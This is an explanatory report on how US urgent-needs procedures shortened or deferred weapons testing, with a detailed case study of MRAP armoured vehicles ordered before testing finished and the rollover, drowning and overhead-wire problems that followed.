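# Urgent operational needs and the fielding of weapons before full testing

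## What are urgent needs channels, and which tests do they shorten or postpone?

An urgent needs channel is a set of procedures armed forces use to buy equipment and get it to troops faster than their ordinary purchasing system allows. The United States built its present channel during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, when the enemy's weapons and tactics kept changing but the Pentagon could normally take decades to choose, fund and build a major weapon. The channel starts with an urgent operational need, a commander's formal request for equipment whose absence threatens lives or a mission. If the problem concerns more than one service, the request is called a joint urgent operational need.

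Urgent needs requests produced bomb detectors, surveillance balloons, armoured trucks and machine translators for Afghan languages. According to *Urgent Warfighter Needs* (2012), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, the Department of Defense reported at least $76.9 billion in funding for joint and single-service urgent needs over fiscal years 2005 to 2010. Some of the equipment reached troops before anyone had finished testing it. AI companies face a related choice when they decide how long to test a new model before release.

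### The ordinary order of tests

A major American weapon normally goes through three kinds of test before full production. In developmental testing, engineers check whether the system meets its specifications. The developer or the programme office buying the system runs most of this work, which begins with the first prototypes. In live fire testing, testers attack the system with real munitions to learn how well it and its crew survive. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the system under realistic conditions, with the maintenance and supplies they would have in the field.

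These activities overlap, but federal law bars a major programme from going beyond a small initial production run until it has completed its live fire and operational testing. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the test office) oversees both kinds of testing, independently of the programmes that buy weapons, and sends its findings to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. It judges whether a system is effective (it does the job), suitable (troops can keep it running and use it safely) and survivable (it withstands the threat).

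On a test track, engineers can check whether a new armoured truck stops within the specified distance and whether its axles last for the specified mileage. To learn what a mine under the hull does to the legs of the people inside, testers have to blow up a real truck with instrumented dummies in the seats, because the shock travels through the floor, seat and footrest in ways that are hard to calculate. A truck that does well in both tests can still disappoint soldiers. The gunner may not be able to see the ground beside the vehicle, a crew in body armour may need a full minute to climb out, or mechanics may wait three weeks for a filter. Operational testing, with troops in field exercises, finds faults like these, but it is a poor substitute for the engineers' work. A breakdown in an exercise is a single failure on one day in one climate, and the troops may have no idea which part caused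 it.

Testing before production matters because faults cost more to fix when they are found late. A fault found in a prototype can be corrected in the drawings, but if it is found after a thousand trucks have been built, all of them need repair, some in a war zone. Producing and fielding a system while testing continues is usually called concurrency, and urgent needs channels deliberately accept a good deal of it.

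### Where the channel came from

In December 2002, Congress created the legal basis for urgent needs channels in section 806 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2003, which required the Secretary of Defense to write procedures for buying and deploying equipment rapidly. In 2004 the Secretary's office set up the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell, which assigns approved joint needs to a service or agency and follows them up. In July 2005 the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued an instruction on how to check and fund urgent requests from commanders and field the equipment. According to a GlobalSpec catalogue summary, the instruction was meant to speed up the fielding of systems that were already available, not to replace the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), then the Pentagon's normal process for deciding what the forces needed.

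The two-year limit began as a working rule. It was not in the 2005 instruction, but officials told GAO that they approved a need only if they expected to close the gap within two years. Congress then wrote the limit into the authorisation act for fiscal year 2011, which reserved the urgent process for capabilities that the department could field within 2 to 24 months.

That 24-month limit is now in the U.S. Code's *Procedures for urgent acquisition and deployment of capabilities*, with three other conditions. The equipment must not require substantial development, its technology must be proven and available, and a fixed-price contract must be a sensible way to buy it. As of December 2024, the Secretary could make exceptions to all four conditions. The law also covered, as a separate category, anything the department could develop or buy through its rapid prototyping and rapid fielding pathways,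 and, since 2023, some purchases to refill American stockpiles after an attack on an ally or partner. A Pentagon instruction on urgent buying, which the Department of the Air Force's *Urgent Capability Acquisition* (2025) reprints word for word, also caps costs at $525 million for research, development and testing, or $3.065 billion for procurement, in 2020 dollars.

### From a request in theatre to the first delivery

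Anyone may write the request. The first general, admiral or senior civilian in the chain of command must then certify that the need is urgent, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the request went to the commander of American forces in the theatre and then to Central Command, the combatant command responsible for operations across the whole region.

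If the combatant command endorses the request, it goes to the Joint Staff, which works for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. A board there considers whether leaving the gap open could threaten lives or the success of a combat mission. If it could, the board convenes a working group to collect more information and advises the deputy director for requirements on whether to validate the need. According to DAU, this usually takes from days to a couple of weeks. Validation establishes that the need is real and urgent, but it doesn't settle what to buy. In hard cases, that decision takes longer than all the earlier steps combined.

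The Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell next assigns the validated need to a sponsor, the service or agency responsible for meeting it. For roadside bombs the sponsor was generally the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization, a Pentagon body created for that problem. The sponsor picks an ordinary programme office, a research laboratory or an engineering centre to do the work. Some needs, such as night-vision sniper equipment, have a roughly known solution. But one need in GAO's sample called for a way to detect home-made explosives from a distance, and nobody knew which sensor would do it. Before tasking anyone with development, the bomb organisation spent seven months bringing specialists together, setting out how troops would use such a device and checking that the idea could work.

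The sponsor then takes money from its own lower-priority work because, according to DAU, there is no standing fund for urgent needs that arise in the middle of a budget year. It can make small transfers internally, but larger ones need the approval of four congressional committees. Once the money is available, the organisation awards a contract, often by extending an existing one, skipping competition, or letting a contractor start before the two sides have agreed a price. The last step is first fielding, when the first equipment reaches the theatre. The unit that asked for it may have gone home by then. Officials for 15 of the 45 projects that GAO reviewed had problems because units rotated in and out of the war zone, and some responded by contacting the next commanders, or training their troops, before they deployed.

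### What the rules relax

Urgent programmes usually do without the test and evaluation master plan that ordinary programmes write, which sets out every test the system will undergo, with the resources and schedule for each. According to DAU's *Test & Evaluation*, which quotes the Pentagon's instructions, they normally use a shorter plan that covers the schedule, the types of test, the test environment and the equipment required. The official in charge of the programme approves this plan.

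The amount of independent scrutiny depends on whether the test office has placed the programme under its oversight. The office monitors all urgent programmes and selects some for oversight. A selected programme still needs no master plan, but it must submit its operational and live fire test plans to the office for approval 60 days before testing starts. This requirement is lighter than usual, since DAU's *Development Milestone* treats a plan for the required pre-deployment assessment as generally adequate for the operational part. For programmes outside the office's oversight, the service decides. Under the instruction, such a programme "may require a rapid and focused operational assessment", with live fire testing if applicable, before troops receive the equipment.

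The Secretary of Defense may also let a programme defer some testing until after fielding if he or she finds that the tests would unnecessarily impede the deployment of equipment that troops need.

The statute still requires the department's procedures to include an operational assessment that follows rules from the test office, and whoever decides on deployment must be told of any way the equipment falls short of the original request. Unusually, Congress also barred the procedures from requiring that a deficiency found in the assessment be the determining factor in the decision to deploy. An official can still hold equipment back because of a bad assessment, but the department cannot write a rule under which a failed assessment stops deployment automatically. The law comes much closer to such a rule for ordinary major programmes, where full production has to wait for the tests.

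As DAU explains the instruction, the programme does not have to fix every deficiency the assessment finds, even those affecting safety, before production or deployment. DAU's guide summarises the approach as "Fast is more important than perfect." The official in charge consults the users and decides which faults to fix first and which risks to accept.

Checks continue after delivery, at least on paper. The combatant command must assess the equipment's usefulness within six months of fielding. The programme office must also make its own assessment, in the field if practical. The law gives the test office access to operational records so that it can complete its evaluation of systems that were sent to war early. The office describes some of these systems in early fielding reports.

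Critics who say that urgent equipment "bypassed" testing may mean either that a short assessment replaced a long programme of trials or that the Secretary deferred the same tests until later. Deferring a test leaves troops exposed to an undetected fault until the test is done, whereas a fault that no test was planned to find can stay hidden until the equipment fails in use.

### Rapid acquisition authority and the middle tier

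Two other arrangements have similar names and often come up in the same discussions. Rapid acquisition authority is a legal power that the Secretary of Defense or the deputy secretary can use to speed up an urgent purchase. Most of the steps described above don't require it.

To invoke it, one of the two must determine in writing that a gap has caused or is likely to cause combat casualties, could lead to loss of life or critical mission failure in a current or expected operation, or stems from a serious cyber attack. The Secretary then names a senior official to get the equipment deployed, with the goal of awarding a contract within 15 days. That official may waive any law or regulation on research, development, testing, production or contracting that would unnecessarily impede the purchase. This is close to a full bypass, but the official cannot waive criminal or civil penalties, the laws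 on spending appropriated money, or the requirements of the urgent needs section itself. On a plain reading, this last exception preserves the operational assessment, because the same section requires it.

Rapid acquisition authority also lets the department redirect money that Congress gave it for something else, without the usual approvals. The U.S. Code caps this at $200 million a year for each of the three kinds of emergency, plus $50 million a year for starting projects on the rapid prototyping and fielding pathways, for a total of $650 million. Spending on urgent needs averaged almost $13 billion a year between 2005 and 2010. Today's authority could cover only a small part of spending at that level, and the rest would have to come through ordinary budget transfers and appropriations.

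The middle tier pathway is for programmes that should take between two and five years, and it requires no emergency. Its rapid prototyping branch aims to field a working prototype within five years of an approved requirement. Under the statutory text that CustomsMobile reproduces, the rapid fielding branch uses proven technology and aims to begin production within six months and complete fielding within five years. A joint emergent operational need concerns an operation that commanders expect, while an urgent need comes from one already under way. DAU places emergent needs in the urgent channel, with its two-year horizon, rather than in the middle tier.

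### How fast the channel was

GAO's study is the best public measurement of the channel's speed during the wars. GAO started with the 70 joint urgent needs that the Joint Staff validated between April 2008 and December 2010. It selected all 14 with estimated costs above $100 million and a random 14 of the rest, but later dropped three. The remaining 25 needs led to 45 projects, which GAO calls initiatives, and 30 of these had enough schedule data to show how long fielding took or would take.

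Twenty-six of those 30 had met or were expected to meet the two-year mark. The 21 that had already reached troops took a median of 13 months, and the nine still in progress were expected to take a median of 19. Eleven took a year or less. A tow truck for disabled mine-resistant vehicles arrived within six months, partly because a contractor had foreseen the demand and built one before the formal request. Four projects took or were expected to take 27 months or more. One was a handheld biometric device whose managers dealt with five contracting officers before they could sign a contract.

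These figures slightly understate how long the channel takes. GAO measured from validation, which excluded the weeks or months that a request spent in the theatre and at the combatant command. It stopped measuring at the first delivery, when most units might still be waiting. The 13-month median also leaves out the nine slower projects that had not yet delivered. Of the 30 projects, 19 reported delays, and 12 of those were at least three months behind their first estimates. GAO warned that its results do not extend to urgent needs in general. Still, a median of 13 months is fast for a system whose ordinary programmes can last decades.

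The pattern behind the median is odd. Products that the department could buy off the shelf took slightly longer to arrive than products that needed new technology:

| Type of solution | Median months from validation to contract | Median months from contract to first fielding | Median months in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off the shelf | 9.5 | 4 | 13.5 |
| Modified off the shelf | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| New technology development | 2 | 9 | 11 |

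A project's head start mattered more than the maturity of its technology. All 13 of the modified and newly developed products built on work that was already under way when the need arrived, but only three of the eight off-the-shelf purchases did. For the other five, officials had to find a product, money and a contract from scratch.

Funding and contracting account for much of the remaining variation, and the time saved there did not come out of testing. Projects that used existing contracts reached contract award six months sooner at the median, and those that let work begin before agreeing a price reached it five months sooner. In 2008 the median wait from validation to funding was nine months. By 2010, after the Pentagon had set up a group of senior officials to speed up urgent projects, no project in the sample waited more than a month.

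Officials named tests as one source of delay, alongside late funding and slow contracts. In one project, the testers asked for three to four months, but the schedule allowed eight weeks. Another team shipped its equipment to Afghanistan, then waited three months for the ground station, network and aircraft to be accredited.

The bomb organisation ran side-by-side tests of two detectors for buried and non-metallic bombs. Its first choice, the Mini-Handheld Standoff Mine Detection System, failed to meet the requirements, and at first the alternative, Minehound, did too. The Army Research Laboratory corrected Minehound's problems, while the other device's would have taken longer to fix. The tests and modifications, together with a slow selection process, contributed to a ten-month gap between when the task was assigned and when funding arrived. Without the tests and modifications, soldiers might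 have searched for bombs with a detector that did not meet the requirements.

### The rules after the reforms of 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon has since rebuilt much of the requirements system surrounding the channel. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the department to abolish JCIDS within 120 days, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development* reported. The order returned most requirements decisions to the services and left a council of senior officers to rank the joint force's main operational problems each year. The Joint Forces Requirement Process replaced the JCIDS policy on 15 January 2026, according to DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*.

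A wider reform of military buying followed in November 2025 with the *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of the Department of War, a secondary name the Department of Defense had adopted that September. The strategy puts groups of related programmes under portfolio acquisition executives. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, these executives gain authority over a team of specialists, including testing experts, and may give up requirements to meet operational priorities. *Draft Memo Offers First Look at Pentagon Acquisition Reforms*, published by Air & Space Forces Magazine before the accompanying memorandum was released, reports that a draft also called for more adaptable approaches to testing.

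The rules specific to urgent needs have hardly changed. On 9 December 2025, a month after the strategy came out, the Department of the Air Force reissued the urgent buying instruction with the Pentagon's 2019 text intact, including the duties of the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell and the test office. DAU's log, which runs to April 2026, lists no replacement for the instruction, and in July 2026 DAU's *Policies & Guidance* still listed it and the Department of Defense's *Rapid Fulfillment of Combatant Commander Urgent Operational Needs* (2012) as the governing policy. The Department of Defense did issue a new general instruction on operational and live fire testing in December 2024, but the deferral rule that DAU quotes comes from the 2020 version.

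The urgent buying instruction requires the Joint Staff to validate joint needs under JCIDS, a process the department has since replaced. The two-year horizon, the short assessment before deployment and the reviews afterwards do not depend on JCIDS and remain in place.

The reforms may matter more for ordinary weapons. Hegseth said the aim was to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The department has accepted that trade-off through the urgent needs channel for two decades, but for equipment that a commander at war had requested and that it could supply within about two years. A portfolio executive could now accept a similar trade-off for a weapon that no commander at war has yet requested. A Council on Foreign Relations article that quotes Hegseth broadly favours the reforms and supports taking more risk, but warns that the reforms will fail if they undermine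 the testing that verifies whether new capabilities work.

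## How were thousands of MRAP vehicles ordered before testing was finished?

Mine Resistant Ambush Protected vehicles (MRAPs) are heavy armoured trucks built to survive mines and improvised explosive devices (IEDs), such as roadside bombs. The United States bought them quickly for Iraq and Afghanistan, where IEDs accounted for about 75 percent of casualties, according to GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008). By July 2008, Congress had provided more than $22 billion for the programme and manufacturers had built over half of the planned fleet, but some tests were still running.

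### A hull shaped for blasts from below

South African engineers developed the basic MRAP design between the early 1960s and the mid-1970s, as Blakeman, Gibbs and Jeyasingam (2008) recount in *Study of the Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicle Program*. They raised the chassis and gave the hull a V-shaped underside. American troops in Iraq mostly drove Humvees, light military trucks with flat bottoms. When a bomb explodes under a flat floor, gas and soil hit it almost squarely and drive it up into the occupants' feet and seats. A V-shaped hull deflects much of the gas and soil sideways, so it absorbs less force. The extra height lets the blast spread and weaken before it reaches the hull.

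Weight also helps, because a blast that delivers an upward impulse J to a vehicle of mass m throws it at a speed of roughly J/m, so doubling the mass halves the speed. The first MRAPs weighed 14 to 24 tons, according to Feickert's 2009 briefing for Congress, *Mine-Resistant, Ambush-Protected (MRAP) Vehicles*.

The Marine Corps' original statement of need asked for protection against at least 30 pounds (14 kilograms) of TNT under any wheel. *The Study of the Rapid Acquisition Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicle* (Bulkley and Davis, 2013) lists its other demands, including shock-absorbing seats, a four-point harness for every occupant, and outer parts that would break away in an explosion and that mechanics could replace on the spot. A bomb could still wreck an MRAP, but the aim was to keep the crew alive and, if possible, leave a truck worth repairing. The trade-off was a vehicle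 much bigger and less manoeuvrable than a Humvee.

### Nine vendors and a race to build

Several companies already made MRAP-type vehicles, and American bomb-disposal teams had used a few since 2003. Marine commanders asked for more in February 2005 but did not get them. In October 2006, Central Command combined two newer requests into a joint urgent operational need for 1,185 vehicles. Marine Corps Systems Command, which ran the purchase for all the services, invited bids two weeks later and signed contracts with nine companies on 26 January 2007.

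The military signed contracts with several companies because no single one could build enough trucks in time. The requirement then grew to 7,774 vehicles by May 2007 and 15,374 by September, and in 2008 it stood at 15,838. The last figure includes 133 vehicles for ballistic tests, according to a GAO table. Blakeman and colleagues point out that the rapid procedures for urgent needs covered only smaller programmes at the time, so MRAP had to follow the ordinary rules for a major weapon. Its managers carried out the usual steps at the same time instead of one after another.

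The Marine Corps first ordered four test vehicles from each company. Each company had 60 days to deliver them and earned a $100,000 bonus for each vehicle it delivered early. Testers took the vehicles in order of arrival. Each contract allowed orders of up to 4,100 vehicles a year, which was at first enough for one company to supply the whole programme. The programme office did not promise a production order to every company whose vehicles passed.

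On 14 and 23 February 2007, the Marine Corps ordered 395 production vehicles from five companies before testing them. A panel had judged these companies low-risk based on their designs, factories, prices and past work. According to Blakeman and colleagues, the programme manager deliberately accepted the risk so that production lines would be running by the time the vehicles passed. Companies that the panel rated as riskier had to pass the first tests before receiving a production order. Programme officials told GAO that they based later orders on test results, among other things.

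On 30 May 2008, manufacturers had built or were under contract to build 14,146 of the 15,374 MRAP vehicles then planned, although the programme still lacked the live fire and operational test reports required for full production. The programme office had bought the vehicles in successive lots of low-rate initial production, the early run that normally supplies test vehicles and prepares the factory. Senior officials approved the lots, starting with up to 749 vehicles in February 2007. Blakeman and colleagues treat 10 percent of the planned total as the limit on such production, but the Army regulation they quote says only that major programmes must report any larger quantity.

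On 2 May 2007 Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the MRAP programme the department's top purchasing priority. A month later he gave it a DX rating, which requires suppliers to fill its orders before any order without that rating. The department also paid to expand steel and tyre production, and the Secretary of the Army waived a restriction on foreign armour steel. Some manufacturers bought steel and opened factories with their own money before they had orders. Monthly deliveries rose from 64 in May 2007 to 1,189 in December.

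The trucks left the factory without radios, navigation displays or the jammers that block the signals used to set off bombs. A Navy centre in Charleston, South Carolina, fitted these afterwards, because each service used different equipment and the manufacturers could keep building while the services decided what went where. Technicians had to work with 27 major layouts and check that the antennas did not interfere with one another. In one company's vehicles, they had to remove the communications rack and reinstall it at 90 degrees to make the equipment fit. The first ten trucks waited an average of almost 14 days for work to start, and the work took another 14. By March 2008 the centre took less than ten days on average to finish a vehicle, including under two days of installation. Bulkley and Davis count the stop in Charleston as a delay to the finished vehicle, but GAO found that the centre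 had kept pace with production.

### Why crew protection came first

The Aberdeen Test Center in Maryland did most of the developmental testing, in three phases. About 90 percent of the first phase concerned survivability and 10 percent automotive performance. Testers set off explosives against vehicles with instrumented dummies inside, and a platoon of soldiers and a platoon of marines briefly tried out the vehicles. To pass, a vehicle needed a "green" rating (no deficiencies) for survivability, but only an "amber" rating (some minor deficiencies) for automotive performance and the user trial.

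The second phase added longer drives, a tougher blast standard, and the radios and other electronics. In the first phase, testers had loaded the trucks with dead weight instead, because nobody had settled which equipment each service would install. The third phase raised the blast standard again to match newer bombs and extended the driving to 12,000 miles per vehicle. It also covered nearby lightning strikes, electromagnetic pulses, and decontamination after a nuclear, biological or chemical attack. In separate operational tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, troops drove the vehicles on missions modelled on those in Iraq and Afghanistan.

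It made sense to put the blast tests first. Protection was the only reason to buy an MRAP instead of another Humvee, and it depends on the shape and strength of the hull, which a mechanic in Iraq cannot change. Units can more easily tolerate many other faults for a while. If an alternator keeps failing, the unit can carry spares and call a technician, and the early contracts supplied one company representative for every ten vehicles.

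Reliability also takes a long time to measure. The specification required an average of at least 1,200 miles between failures serious enough to stop a mission. If failures come at random, a truck that exactly meets this requirement has a 61 percent chance of driving 600 miles without one, and a truck that fails twice as often has a 37 percent chance. Completing 600 miles without a failure is therefore weak evidence that a truck meets the requirement. Over 12,000 miles, the first truck would average 10 failures and the second 20, a difference that testers could begin to detect. Waiting for testers to drive that far would have kept troops in Humvees for months longer.

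The argument for ordering MRAPs before testing was finished is weaker when it comes to handling. A tall, heavy truck that tips over can injure the crew its hull was meant to protect, and Feickert mentions frequent MRAP rollovers. Mechanics also cannot do much about a high centre of gravity. More handling tests in the first phase would have been worth some delay, though perhaps not the year or so that the full programme took.

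Aberdeen sped up the first phase by expanding its test capacity. It invested $12 million in its blast ranges and tripled their capacity between December 2006 and March 2007, and it increased its stock of test dummies from eight to 45 over the programme. It also had several vehicles of each type, so it could run driving and blast tests at the same time. With a single prototype, it would have had to finish the driving tests before blowing up the vehicle. The manufacturers kept staff on site, so they could change a design and have it retested quickly.

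### Deliveries overtake the tests

Production and testing proceeded as follows. The delivery figures come from GAO. The order figures for September and December 2007 are based on totals from Bulkley and Davis, with an August contract for 725 vehicles added to their July total of 5,690.

| End of month | Vehicles ordered | Vehicles delivered | State of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | about 6,400 | 871 | First phase over, second and third under way, operational tests about to begin |
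| December 2007 | 11,881 | 3,355 | Operational tests in their third month |
| May 2008 | 14,173 | 9,121 | Operational tests one month from their end, third phase due to finish in August |

The 871 vehicles came from the five companies that won most of the orders. They amounted to less than 6 percent of the eventual requirement, so at that point manufacturers could still have built most of the fleet to a corrected design. But the Marine Corps had already ordered about 40 percent of the fleet. By May 2008 the companies had delivered 9,121 of the 15,838 vehicles required, or about 58 percent, and the Marine Corps had ordered 14,173, or about 90 percent. The operational tests ended in June.

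These percentages make officials seem somewhat less informed than they were, since four of the five companies' vehicles had already finished operational testing when GAO completed its review. The percentages also count vehicles as delivered once they were handed over to the government. Only about 6,600 had reached units by July 2008, because the rest still had to go through Charleston and travel to the war zones.

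Even so, the results came too late to affect most of the fleet. The Department of Defense's test office concluded in its fiscal year 2008 entry, *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicles*, that operational need had made this approach necessary, and that the "minimal testing" done beforehand left little opportunity to change the designs before troops used the vehicles.

### What the early tests caught

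One of the nine companies could not deliver its test vehicles in time, and the Marine Corps ended its contract at no cost. The first phase of tests then eliminated three more, Textron, Oshkosh Truck and Protected Vehicles. The test office's entry for the previous year, also titled *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicles*, attributes their elimination to shortfalls in blast protection, automotive performance and usefulness on missions.

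Oshkosh and Protected Vehicles were among the five companies with production orders from February, so the government now owned trucks that it would not send to war. GAO counts 110 of them, while the test office and Blakeman and colleagues count 160, which Blakeman and colleagues say cost $23 million. That is about $144,000 each, well below the $300,000 to $550,000 that Bulkley and Davis list for the smaller MRAPs, so it may not be the full cost. Even at $550,000 each, 160 trucks would have cost $88 million, or 0.4 percent of the money appropriated by 2008. Because of the early orders, the three other companies were already preparing for production when their vehicles passed.

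Results from the first phase also contradicted the panel's paper assessment. Oshkosh had a low-risk design, modern factories and a good record on government contracts, but its vehicle failed. The panel had rated Navistar's military subsidiary a higher risk because it had never built an armoured vehicle, relied on a foreign supplier for its armour and offered an unproven bolted hull. Its truck passed, and Navistar became the largest supplier, with orders for 5,214 vehicles by mid-2008. Without the blast tests, the programme could have bought thousands of the wrong truck.

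### The price of finding faults late

In 2008 GAO found that building, testing and fielding the vehicles at the same time had delivered an urgently needed capability but had raised the risks to performance, upkeep and cost. Most vehicles met the blast requirement in the first phase, but driving tests exposed shortcomings in reliability, handling and safety in every company's vehicles. GAO could not publish the details because they were classified. In *Rapid Acquisition of MRAP Vehicles*, Sullivan (2009) testified for GAO that the programme's schedule and performance had been "very good overall", though the vehicles had needed design changes and repairs after production.

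The upkeep problem came mainly from buying five companies' designs at once, each with its own parts and repair procedures. The original support plan assumed a small fleet with a short life, with one company representative for every ten vehicles. That was manageable for 1,185 trucks, but 15,838 would have required nearly 1,600 representatives, many of them in a war zone. The programme office had to start training military mechanics on several designs instead. Haste also weakened its bargaining. Feickert reports that the Pentagon's Inspector General found that officials had probably overpaid by $45.7 million for some 2,900 vehicles because they had not properly checked whether the prices were fair.

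A change on the production line helps only the trucks not yet built, so the cost of correcting a fault discovered late grew with every month's deliveries. One later refit, a new suspension that the Marines chose for rough ground in Afghanistan, reportedly cost $160,000 per vehicle. At that price, repairing every truck would have cost about $139 million for the 871 vehicles delivered by September 2007 and nearly $1.5 billion for the 9,121 delivered by May 2008. With five manufacturers, engineers may also have to design the same repair several times. They then have to test the altered vehicles again, in case the repair has weakened something else.

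Before the first phase of tests was over, insurgents were making more use of explosively formed penetrators, bombs that drive a slug of metal through thick armour. The programme responded with extra side armour. The added weight required stronger suspension parts, and some vehicles had to be modified before they could carry the armour.

More testing in early 2007 would not have prevented that refit, because the enemy's weapons had changed and the new suspension was needed largely for the fighting that had shifted to Afghanistan. Longer driving tests could have exposed the reliability and handling faults sooner, when only hundreds of trucks needed fixing. The test office's director wrote in its *FY 2010 Annual Report* that testing had shown some MRAPs needed improvements and that the programme had made them rapidly. The next model was a lighter all-terrain MRAP for Afghanistan, and the office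 used what it had learned to write a test plan for finding its vulnerabilities early.

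## What went wrong with MRAP vehicles in Iraq and Afghanistan?

The 2007 driving tests found handling, reliability and safety problems in every company's MRAP, but GAO could not publish the details. Accident records and later test reports describe many of the problems. Some came from the height and weight that protected the crew. Others arose because a protection requirement did not cover a weapon insurgents were already using, and because the vehicles moved from Iraqi roads to Afghan valleys. More testing would have helped with only some of these problems.

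### Rollovers and drownings

A truck tips over once its centre of gravity moves past the wheels on one side. If the left and right wheels are a distance w apart and the centre of gravity is at height h, the tangent of the tipping angle is w/(2h). A truck with wheels 2 metres apart would tip at 45 degrees if its centre of gravity were 1 metre above the ground, and at about 36 degrees if it were 1.4 metres above the ground. Real trucks tip at smaller angles because the tyres and springs on the lower side compress.

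Raising an MRAP's hull further from the blast also raised its centre of gravity. Brigadier General Michael Brogan, the Marine officer in charge of the programme, acknowledged this trade-off to the Associated Press in a story that CBS News ran in July 2008 as *Normal Driving A Risk For Military Trucks*. His remedy was to give drivers more driving practice.

Tilting also shifts weight onto the lower wheels. In the example with the higher centre of gravity, those wheels carry half the load on level ground but about 69 percent at a tilt of 15 degrees. Many roads in Iraq and Afghanistan ran along raised banks with soft edges, which spring rain weakened further. When an MRAP's wheels sank into a soft edge, the extra load pushed them in deeper.

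The first fatal accident happened north of Baghdad on the night of 23 April 2008. Six soldiers were crossing an irrigation canal in a Caiman, a 19-ton MRAP nine feet tall. The driver began a 90-degree turn at 5 miles per hour and swung the wheel too quickly. The rear tyres caught the dirt shoulder, which began to collapse, and when he accelerated to get clear, the truck fell on its side and slid into ten feet of water. At 5 miles per hour, even a turn within a 54-foot circle produces a sideways force of only about 6 percent of the truck's weight, so the collapsing bank did far more than the turn to tip it over.

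The vehicle's power failed, leaving the crew in the dark. Three of the four soldiers in the rear survived in an air pocket until rescuers pulled them out through the roof turret. The fourth drowned after his gear snagged. A lieutenant in the front, who was not wearing his seat belt, fell to the back and also drowned. Troops who came to help could not pry off the inch-thick windscreen or pull open the armoured door. On 29 June, three Special Forces soldiers drowned when their RG-31, the smallest MRAP then in use, rolled into a canal in southern Afghanistan.

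More handling tests probably would not have prevented these deaths. The Pentagon's lead safety officer for MRAPs said in *Officials Strive to Reduce Preventable MRAP Accidents* (Miles, 2008) that the designers had understood the rollover risk from the start. Officials went ahead because the trucks protected troops from bombs, and they relied on mandatory driver training to limit rollovers.

Testers could have checked how quickly a crew could escape an overturned MRAP without first driving the trucks for thousands of miles. They could have laid an early truck on its side and timed a crew in full gear getting out. The Army's safety centre recommended rollover drills in an alert a month after the April accident, when thousands of MRAPs were already in use.

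### How often did MRAPs crash?

The Associated Press reported at least 66 MRAP accidents from November 2007 to June 2008, nearly 40 of them rollovers. By late July the Pentagon had counted 78 accidents and 43 rollovers. About three-quarters of the rollovers happened in rural areas, according to Feickert's 2008 briefing. By mid-May, more than 150 attacks had killed seven MRAP occupants, according to a Pentagon figure in the same briefing. Five more had drowned in rollovers by the end of June, so accidents caused a substantial share of the deaths in these trucks.

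*Prevention of Injury in Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicle Accidents* (Pakulski, Johnson and colleagues, 2013) analysed two sets of military records for October 2006 to June 2009. One listed 321 accidents across all the services, but often without the number of people hurt. The Army's own records were more complete and covered 130 accidents involving 220 people, of whom 95 were injured and nine died. Only 37 of these accidents were rollovers, but they caused all nine deaths, five of them by drowning. The most common cause of injury was heavy armoured doors, hatches and hoods, which accounted for 22 of the 73 accidents in which someone was hurt.

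These records can't be used to calculate an accident rate per mile or per trip, because they leave out journeys that ended safely. The Army figures give about seven deaths per 100 recorded accidents, or 24 per 100 recorded rollovers. Both ratios are probably too high, since units are less likely to report minor accidents than fatal ones.

From late July 2008 to August 2009, MRAPs had roughly one rollover a month for every 1,000 vehicles. This estimate draws on another Pentagon analysis, cited by Pakulski and colleagues, which found 178 rollovers among 420 accidents from November 2007 to August 2009. If its definitions match those of the earlier count, subtracting the 43 rollovers known by late July 2008 leaves 135 in the following 13 months. GAO put the number of MRAPs with units at about 6,600 in July 2008, and Sullivan gave 13,848 a year later, so the estimate assumes an average of 10,000.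 The rate does not account for how much each vehicle was used, and it cannot support a comparison with the Humvee.

It is also unclear whether driver training worked. Monthly rollovers fell from ten in April 2008 to three in June, while the military was increasing training and handing out cards on how to avoid and escape rollovers. But the spring rains were also ending, and over the next year rollovers again averaged about ten a month, in a much larger fleet. *MRAP Rollover Training Simulator Saves Lives* (Freeburg, 2009) describes a machine in Afghanistan for practising escapes. It also reports 144 rollovers by March 2008, far more than other counts. The date is probably a misprint for March 2009, when that total would fit.

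Pakulski and colleagues recommended emergency air supplies for crews and electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to correct a skid. At the time, only a light version of the Caiman had stability control. It would help a driver who swerves on a hard road, but it cannot prevent a rollover when a canal bank collapses under the vehicle.

### Power lines

MRAPs were so tall that they also caught on electric lines that Iraqi residents had strung low over town streets. A live wire could shock the gunner in the roof hatch or anyone touching the metal body. Sixteen of the 420 accidents, or 4 percent, involved contact with power lines.

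Programme officials could have discovered the problem with overhead wires without a proving ground. American bomb-disposal and route-clearance crews had driven MRAPs in Iraq since 2003, and officials could have asked them, or compared the height of a truck and its antennas with that of the wires along the main patrol routes. The Army's vehicle engineers eventually produced an "Overhead Wire Mitigation" kit, which TARDEC (2010), their research centre, listed among its achievements.

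### Bombs beyond the requirement

The blast from an explosively formed penetrator folds a dish-shaped metal plate into a slug and drives it at the vehicle, usually from the roadside. A V-shaped hull offers little help because the slug strikes the side and concentrates its energy on a small spot.

According to GAO, insurgents had turned to these weapons, and to larger bombs, after the Americans added armour to their Humvees. The original MRAP requirement covered mines, IEDs, small arms and rocket-propelled grenades. In 2008 the test office judged the vehicles survivable against the threats in that requirement, but noted that the models differed in how well they withstood stronger ones. More tests against the same requirement would not have fixed this. Improving protection meant changing the requirement and accepting heavier trucks or later delivery.

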